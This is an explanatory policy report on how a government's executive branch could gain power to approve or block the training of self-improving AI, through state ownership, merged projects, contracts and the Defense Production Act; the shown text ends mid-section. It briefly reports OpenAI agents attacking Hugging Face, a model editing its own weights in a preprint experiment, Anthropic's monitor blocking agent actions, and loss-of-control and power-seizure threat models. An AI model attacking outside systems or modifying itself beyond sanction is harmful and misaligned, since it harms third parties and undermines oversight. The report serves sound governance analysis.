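# Executive control over the approval of self-improving AI

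## What it means to approve the training of a self-improving system

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that builds better AI, so each generation of models can speed up the arrival of the next. Researchers also call the process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person at intellectual work would also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For most of the time since, this was a thought experiment. In 2026 some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, began to publish figures on how much of their research their models do.

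Approval authority is the power to permit, refuse, delay or set conditions on the use of an existing AI system to help train its successor. Companies hold almost all of this power today. A national government could acquire it, and the part of government best placed to act quickly is the executive branch, meaning the president or prime minister and the departments under them. It might gain this power by owning the companies, or through defence contracts, export controls, executive orders, emergency powers or secrecy rules. The executive's control would then depend on what there is to approve, and "a training run" covers less than the phrase suggests.

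### From experiments to a finished model

A large AI model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds an enormous quantity of text and other data through the network, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the data better. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, people and automated graders score the model's answers and actions, and further adjustment, much of it by reinforcement learning (RL), makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A frontier training run is this process at about the largest scale any company can manage at the time.

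The final training run comes at the end of a longer effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how the company uses its own AI agents, describes researchers designing improvements, writing tests, building the infrastructure to try ideas at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combining the successful ideas in a core run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If that ratio still holds, a government that approved only the final run would leave 90% of the research computing unreviewed.

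AI agents now work in every part of this effort, though unevenly. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

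In a technology-policy magazine article, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the process mathematically, offers one usable answer. It defines the self-improving unit as the whole research system, which includes the models used for research and the machinery that generates, evaluates, trains and deploys their successors. On that definition, whoever approves self-improvement approves a company's way of working, and a single program that rewrites itself is a special case of such a system.

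### Four points at which a person can say yes or no

A company can delay a training run before it begins. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to work on security and guardrails. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company said that no safety incident prompted the delay. OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

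OpenAI's figures from that period are rare evidence of what a refusal does. On 7 August the company restricted work on one model, Astra, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the RL work it analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and computing for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the drop, so total use barely changed. An authority that refuses one named model should therefore expect the chips to move quickly to other models unless its order also covers the chips.

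Once work is under way, the company decides how much the agents may do without a person. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, rates this on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, an AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Companies extend this permission task by task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. At that volume, people mostly approve the monitoring system rather than individual actions.

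When training ends, the company can use the new model to work on its successor before the public has heard of the new model. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In the terms of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, such a rule lengthens the delay before an improvement speeds up research. In the essay announcing the rule, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the rule close to worthless. He supposes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Under the rule, Anthropic also judges which models advance the frontier and which research counts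 as aimed at capabilities.

Release to customers is the last stage, and most government action so far has applied only to it. It is the easiest stage for outsiders to see, and it is when a model first reaches people who might misuse it. But blocking a release does not stop the company from using the model internally, where it could help build the next one. Approving release and approving training are therefore separate powers, and a government can have one without the other. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill planned by Congressman Khanna that would have a federal agency license both.

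### How far the automation has gone

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days. It reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had worked less total time than humans. Agent time measures only input, and the results were more mixed. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required someone to step in at least once. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

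Eleven days later Anthropic published its own index, based on internal records that included Slack messages. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means AL4 on Epoch's scale. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

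Both companies graded themselves. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found that the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility of a large speed-up before research is fully automated. The second objection matters for approval authority because a rule that waits for AL5 could take effect after most of the acceleration has happened.

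Raw output figures also need careful interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers under every economic model he tried. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

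Faster research does not by itself amount to a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues, in their September paper, separate the two with the idea of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is sufficient to keep speeding up progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Three quantities then matter:

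- *a*, the percentage by which the rate of new algorithmic improvements rises when existing algorithms are 1% better, apart from any help by AI;
- *b*, the percentage by which that rate rises when AI models are 1% more capable;
- *c*, the percentage by which models become more capable when algorithms are 1% better.

In the basic version of the model, progress accelerates on its own if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. If the sum is below 1, efficiency grows more slowly as it rises, and progress eventually stalls unless people or chips are added. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. Whether AI research is different depends on *b* × *c*, the strength of the loop in which better algorithms make better models and better models find better algorithms.

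Cunningham and colleagues then roughly quantify this condition. They find that a one-unit rise in model capability, on an index kept by Epoch AI, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared, so on this estimate the loop does not yet sustain itself. They stress that the data and the model are uncertain, and say that the return has been rising lately. They also allow for "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one kind of algorithm until another part of the process limits progress.

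Newer evidence suggests a faster pace but does not settle the question. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to unpublished results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own benchmark index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. Most research still advanced with AI assistance, and fully autonomous contributions were rare. A doubled pace is compatible with the September estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration. However, computing kept growing, and acceleration would have to continue without that growth to be self-sustaining.

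METR's new figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of models that Anthropic had not yet released. A regulator who sees only released models therefore underestimates the pace of AI development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the findings appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock-market debut. METR's criticism in May suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic shows it, but outsiders still have to take its judgement largely on trust, as would a legislature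 that wanted to set a threshold.

Even less is public about the other developers. *2027*, a post in the personal newsletter therandomarchivist, reports that on 17 November OpenAI rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, "High" for AI self-improvement, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Both would fit the trend, but the newsletter is weak evidence for either.

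### Who decides now, and why it matters

OpenAI writes that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and those people work for OpenAI. The restrictions on Astra in August followed from the Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote for itself. Anthropic's waiting period is likewise its own experiment, which it can lengthen or drop. Some of the people in charge want outside rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models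 that testers find unsafe (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

The decision is an effective point of control for two reasons. Very few organizations have the chips, money and staff for a frontier run, so an authority would need to watch only a few companies; Khanna's planned agency would concentrate on four. The result of one run can also speed up every later run, so approving or blocking it has effects far beyond that one model. If the self-improvement loop did become self-sustaining, delaying one developer by a few months could decide which company or country leads for a long time.

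Small-scale results limit the first reason. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment, not yet peer-reviewed, in which researchers at six American universities gave an openly available model access to its own weights and switched the training tools off. The model edited the weights directly on one graphics chip in a few hours. Its best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. These results are far from the frontier, but they show a form of self-modification that a licence for "training runs" might miss. The researchers want a person to approve every model that a model makes.

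### The division of powers

Constitutional governments split the power to make such decisions. The legislature (Congress in the United States) writes the laws and controls public spending. The executive carries out the laws by signing contracts, issuing licences and orders, running the security agencies and commanding the armed forces. Courts decide whether the executive has kept within the law and can block its actions, but generally only after someone brings a case. The executive can act in a day, while a statute or a lawsuit commonly takes months or years. New model generations now follow one another within months, so a president could approve or refuse several training runs before either of the other branches had acted on the first.

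A leader who escapes these checks could entrench themselves or carry out a self-coup. Entrenchment means using an office to make it much harder for voters, courts or the legislature to remove its holder. It can be done lawfully, for example through new voting rules or loyal appointments. In a self-coup, someone who lawfully holds office seizes powers the law does not give them. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in 1992 when he dissolved the country's Congress with the army's support. Fujimori needed soldiers and officials willing to go along with him, and control over the most capable AI systems could reduce a leader's dependence on such people.

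## Proposals for governments to own, merge or direct AI companies

A company's owners choose the people who run it, so buying a frontier developer is the most obvious way for a government to gain approval authority. How much authority it would gain depends on the size of its holding, the rights that come with the shares and who votes them. Politicians and researchers have proposed arrangements ranging from the state holding a few per cent of a company, with no say in its decisions, to the state running the only laboratory that may train frontier models. Most proposals in between are forms of indirect control, which some writers call soft nationalization, where the state directs a company that stays private.

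### Minority shares

The United States already has a precedent for a minority share. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using federal support it had awarded but not yet paid. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that Intel described the holding in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The same kind of share in OpenAI would give the government no say in whether a training run went ahead and no right to be told about it beforehand.

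Intel is the largest of many such deals. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43, which cost about $30 billion in total, and analysts say the legal authority for some of the structures is untested. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the administration built this portfolio without approval from Congress. Congress had authorized the government to buy bank shares during the 2008 financial crisis.

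Government ownership of frontier AI developers has so far only been discussed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Four weeks later, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered reported talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI. On 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) described a TIME interview in which Trump said of such stakes, "I might." In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalizing frontier laboratories, according to Tgcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

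In late November Trump suggested that the government take a stake in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers train on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid (Townhall, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, 2026). How the government would acquire a stake is also unclear. The government converted grants into Intel shares but has given Nvidia no equivalent funding (The Business Times, *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*).

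Price is a larger obstacle to buying stakes in the AI companies. Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* puts Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion. At that price, a stake the size of the one in Intel would cost about $158 billion, more than five times what the government has committed to its whole portfolio. Either the companies would have to give the shares away, as OpenAI reportedly discussed, or Congress would have to fund the purchase. A gift might be easier for a president, since Congress could not use the budget to attach conditions to it.

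A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions, however small the stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025 (The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) lists it among the administration's deals). The share lets the president block steps such as moving production abroad. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports that some advocates want golden shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is under threat. If the veto covered the training of successor models, the government could refuse any such run while the company kept its profits and control of its daily management.

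Ownership also changes the government's interests. The Intel holding rose in value to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion. A government with a similar holding in a frontier developer would lose money whenever it refused that developer a promising training run, and would gain when it refused a rival's. DeHaven compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

However, the government can influence a company informally without owning shares in it. Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive shortly before the company agreed to its deal. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Trump intervened, although the government owned no part of Nvidia.

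### Public ownership for revenue

US Senator Bernie Sanders argued in mid-2026 that the public should own a 50% stake in the large AI companies. The shares would go into a $7 trillion sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), which would pay every person in the country $1,000 a year. Payments to about 340 million people would total $340 billion a year, or just under 5% of the fund. The fund could sustain that only if the companies paid large dividends or kept rising in value.

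According to Head Topics, Sanders says the shares would also be used to block decisions that hurt Americans and to push for policies that benefit them. This would make the revenue scheme an indirect form of approval authority as well. Shareholders seldom vote on particular projects, so the fund would have to influence training decisions by electing directors. With exactly half the votes, the fund and the other owners could each block the other.

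The fund's effect on executive power would depend mostly on who directs its votes. If the president could do so, the executive branch would gain influence over every company in the scheme at once. Independent trustees with fixed terms would make that harder. Non-voting shares, which Kim says are also attracting interest, would pay the public, as Sanders intends, but would defeat his second aim because they would give officials no influence over training. Sanders's plan remains a proposal. Trump expressed interest in shares within days of it, but in smaller holdings.

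### Partnerships

In a public-private partnership, the company remains a business, and the government contributes money, computing, data or protection in return for an agreed part in the decisions. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to proposing one in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area of thought. But the commission recommended long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have left them in private hands. It did not specify who would approve each training run.

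The closest thing to such a programme so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order that also invokes the Manhattan Project. The order instructs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one research platform, including AI agents that automate parts of scientific work. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department controls its own computers and data, but the order does not require the companies to seek permission before training their commercial models. The mission is a science programme that uses frontier AI, and it falls well short of what the commission asked for.

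In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out frontier training runs together, at facilities with extensive security controls. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if it worked and later bring in the remaining projects. Access to scarce advanced chips would give companies a reason to join. Participating companies could keep their commercial businesses but would share decisions on their largest training runs with the other partners. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one under a single company or country.

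His plan has two weaknesses when applied to self-improving AI. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, but new models now appear within months of one another. He also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power, and he acknowledges that big algorithmic improvements, which AI agents now help to find, would weaken his case.

### Mergers and a single state project

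The best-known proposal for a merger is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the leading laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He imagined either a joint venture between cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, or an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing. Either way, the work would in effect belong to the national-security agencies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

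In one passage of the chapter, Aschenbrenner describes a scenario in which the project's leaders have ambiguous safety results and are considering whether to delay training the model's successor by three months, when they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He wants a government chain of command to make that choice, but he does not say who would have the final word and admits that hardly anyone has worked out the checks and balances. He does suggest Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, noting that even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project.

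Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. By early December 2026 no merger had taken place and Trump had ruled out nationalization, though two years of the forecast period remained.

A government may be able to get the same result without a formal merger. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority, an administration might take up so much computing power that private companies could no longer train frontier models. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

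Full nationalization is the most far-reaching of these proposals. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The companies would lose their models and their right to decide what to train, and their researchers would work for the state directly or as contractors. Compensating the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost trillions of dollars.

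Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a state project is a good idea, but explains how approval could work inside one. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority. Before each important step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority vote. It would vote:

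- before pretraining;
- between pretraining and post-training;
- before the project used the model internally, for example to speed up research;
- before the model received access to further systems, data or computing.

In the third vote, which most directly governs self-improvement, the board could allow internal use for some purposes and forbid it for others. Any member of the technical staff could stop a run immediately, but prolonging the pause would require more senior approval. The president could also order an immediate halt, but the order would have to go through a designated person on the project because the data centre would have no outside network connection.

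Under this arrangement, a president could slow the project alone but would need the board's support to push through an unsafe run. This protection depends on the board's independence, and the supermajority requirement would mean little if the president could dismiss members at will. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause.

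### The argument for consolidation

Supporters of a merger or a single project mainly cite national defence. Their first concern is that a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, and with it years of work. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal weights. He believes that adequate security would require extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centres, and that only a government can provide all of it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

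Supporters of these proposals also want to end the race between firms. A company that pauses for safety may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Aschenbrenner thinks the West may need to give up part of its lead to solve safety problems, and doubts that competing firms would do so together. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise thinks a state project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. She points out that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival pulls ahead.

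To keep the United States ahead of China, Aschenbrenner wants to bring together the best scientists and every available chip. He thinks an advantage of a few months in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could decide a war. He also wants a lead large enough to leave time for safety work, because he fears that the United States would otherwise face the most dangerous decisions while an authoritarian rival was catching up.

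The last argument is that private companies should not control a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons, but the United States has never let one possess a complete bomb. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence will be more powerful than the existing arsenal, and that a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government. He prefers to trust courts, elections and military officers who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained the American state for centuries. He writes that the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

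This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to company executives. It may not support a single project, since a government can command weapons that several contractors build. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is the most careful analysis of whether to have one project. It concludes, with low confidence, that one would be worse than several.

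### Would one project reduce racing?

Forethought agrees that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but expects the benefit to be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competing companies also look for faults in each other's systems, and they publish safety research partly to appear more responsible. A merger would weaken those incentives.

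Another argument for a single project is that fewer attempts mean fewer chances of losing control. Suppose that every project to build superhuman AI has a 5% chance of losing control of it. If four projects run independently, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, compared with 5% for a single project. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the projects being independent. If all four used the same flawed methods, they would tend to fail together, and the combined risk would be much closer to 5%. The risk per project can also vary, and a single rushed project might be more dangerous than several under good regulation.

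The pressure to race with China depends on the size of the American lead, since a bigger lead gives the United States more time to pause later. Forethought accepts that merging AI companies could reduce this pressure, because a single project could pool all the chips and speed up American work now. But it warns that China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently, and that a large state project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might even blockade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, to slow American work.

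Forethought also warns that if Congress funds a project to beat China, the project's leaders may find it very hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. Officials whose task is to win a race will tend to approve the next run, so the body that approves training should probably have a different task from the body that carries it out. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is an attempt at such a separation.

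Merging companies also does not guarantee that a refusal will have any effect. A state project that had to stop work on one model could move its chips to other models, as OpenAI did with Astra, unless its rules covered total computing as well as particular models.

### Would one project be more secure?

A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and the government's best security experts could concentrate on it. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. In September 2024 no AI company had reached level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Stopping the most capable states takes level 5. Hastings-Woodhouse cites another RAND finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by a determined state without government help.

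Forethought sees no reason in principle why the United States could not protect several AI projects without merging them, or set strict standards and make companies pay to meet them. It says it lacks expertise here and could be wrong. It also worries that a single project holding the most valuable technology in the world would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Such a project might also offer attackers more ways in if it employed more people and occupied more buildings than the separate companies would have.

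Forethought distinguishes between weaker thieves and China. Consolidation would probably limit the spread of dangerous AI, because harder-to-steal weights would stop many weaker thieves, such as criminal groups and small states. But it might do little to keep the weights from China, which is one of the most capable attackers and would have a stronger motive than before. The security argument is therefore weakest against China, the adversary that supporters of consolidation worry about most. The argument would be much stronger if the government could protect one project to the highest standard but not three or four. Only people with access to classified security work can judge well whether that is the case.

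### Would one project concentrate power?

Forethought's opposition rests mainly on this effect. Competition among several developers pushes each to sell its best systems, which gives other companies and the public access to AI nearly as capable as the developers' own. A single project could keep its most capable models to itself. It would also remove the outside experts best able to notice if someone had trained a model with hidden loyalties. Because the president and the rest of the government have limited attention, a single project would also work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could.

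Merging the companies into one project would also let a single presidential decision set the pace of all frontier research in the country, and nobody outside the project would have the equipment to show that the decision was wrong. With four separate companies, a president could refuse one and the other three would continue, which would give the public something to compare the decision with.

Good design could reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests a project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Laws could also forbid the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But while competition pushes companies to sell access to their models, a state project would share its models only because its rules required it to, and once it was powerful, its leaders could change or ignore those rules.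 Forethought had seen no plan that seemed strong enough to prevent this.

Aschenbrenner answers that the constitution already restrains a government with nuclear weapons, and he relies on officers to refuse illegal orders. But he writes in a footnote that a company's chief executive would not need the staff's cooperation to seize power, because AI would already do most of their work. The same would apply to whoever led a state project, which weakens his argument.

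*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project that races for dominance with a continuation of light regulation. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers the current path of AI likely to end in catastrophe. They judge the risk of losing control of AI to be high under both options. In their judgement, a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have the technology, but raise the risks of war and of a lasting harmful regime from medium to high. They favour neither option, and want governments to build the means to halt frontier development internationally.

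Forethought thinks that the difference between a well-run single project and a badly run one is greater than the difference between having one project and having several. A project shared by several governments might be harder for any one leader to capture. Forethought explored that idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but published most of it as work in progress and does not plan to take it further.

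### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer rejects every form of state ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He opposes both because they rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, markets are a way of discovering what works, because many firms try different ideas and most fail. He argues that a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which officials are poorly placed to do. He also sees dangers for free speech. He prefers to address the problems that lead people to propose ownership through broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

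Thierer's point about innovation is most persuasive against schemes meant to raise revenue, since a stagnant industry would pay small dividends. It is less persuasive against approval authority, because people who want the government to be able to delay successor training want progress to be slower at certain moments and would not count every delay as a loss. His concern about officials choosing among firms still applies, and it is most serious where the government owns shares in only some developers.

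Supporters of public ownership dispute his account of its costs. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook its civic benefits. Kim draws on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power corporation in his title. In the 1920s Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and the authority it later created by statute helped lay the foundations for economic growth. Trump's share purchases, however, have no comparable approval from Congress. Aschenbrenner adds that state control of the military technology need not end private business. Boeing developed bombers with the government and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner.

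The harder disagreement is about whether ordinary regulation, Thierer's preferred alternative, would work. Aschenbrenner says he would almost never support heavy government involvement in industry, but he believes ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week. That is a serious objection to detailed rules that take years to write, but less so to a regulator that can withhold permission. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve individual training runs in advance, as they now do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Forethought likewise suggests that a central body could approve the training of significantly more capable AI while several companies continue to compete. Under either plan, the state could block the training of a successor without owning any part of the company.

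## Defence contracts and the power to compel production

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can direct an AI company without owning any of it. As a customer, it can write conditions into its contracts. It can also bar a company's products from its supply chain. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president can order a company to accept defence contracts. In early 2026 the department demanded new terms from Anthropic, threatened to use the DPA against it, and then excluded it from the supply chain.

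### Contract terms

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Under the clause, the department may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The clause covers the use of a finished model and gives the department no say over whether the developer trains the next one.

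Contracts can still affect how developers train models. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin records that Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations, so the Pentagon already has authority to approve which successors enter its own systems. If it also insists that a model stop refusing certain tasks, it may in effect be telling the company how to train the next one.

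### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Three of the DPA's seven original titles remain in use. The four that lapsed included a power to requisition property.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the Title I power to command companies into two parts. The president can move a defence order ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. Under such an order, an AI company would have to serve the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. It has barely used the allocation power since, so courts have had little occasion to interpret it.

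Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that priority orders could crowd out private training runs. An allocation order could assign a developer's chips to someone else. However, the president can control the general distribution of a material on the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Only a compelled contract could make a company train a model against its will.

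Title III lets the president offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan announced in October 2026 to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output. The president waived some of the statute's requirements for such spending, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). A similar determination could help pay for a developer's data centre or power supply in return for conditions on what the developer trained there. The developer could decline the money, so Title III does not let the president compel it to produce a successor.

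The president has wide discretion over who receives these funds. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest payment went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence.

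Title VII of the act lets the government gather information from industry. President Biden used it in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which made companies report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with safety-test results and how they protected model weights. Companies did not need the government's permission for these runs. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. An office that wanted to refuse training runs would first need to know about them, and the government could use Title VII to make companies report them.

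The same title allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies cooperate under government supervision and gain a defence against antitrust claims. Frontier developers could use one to share computing power or to agree on a slower pace of training, either of which might otherwise lead to an antitrust lawsuit. Companies could decline to join, but officials would decide whether to sponsor the agreement and on what terms.

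The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, but Title I, Title III and most of Title VII expire unless Congress renews them. The renewal in force when Rozenshtein wrote in February ran through September 2026. The administration used Title III again in October, so it evidently considers the temporary titles still in force. The likely basis is a stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* says the law extends various expiring authorities until 11 December, though the article does not mention the DPA by name. If the law covers the DPA, the power to compel contracts will lapse on that date unless Congress renews it.

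### An existing model or a new one

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis the day after Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. He argues that the legality of an order under Title I depends on whether the government demands a product the company already makes or one it would have to create.

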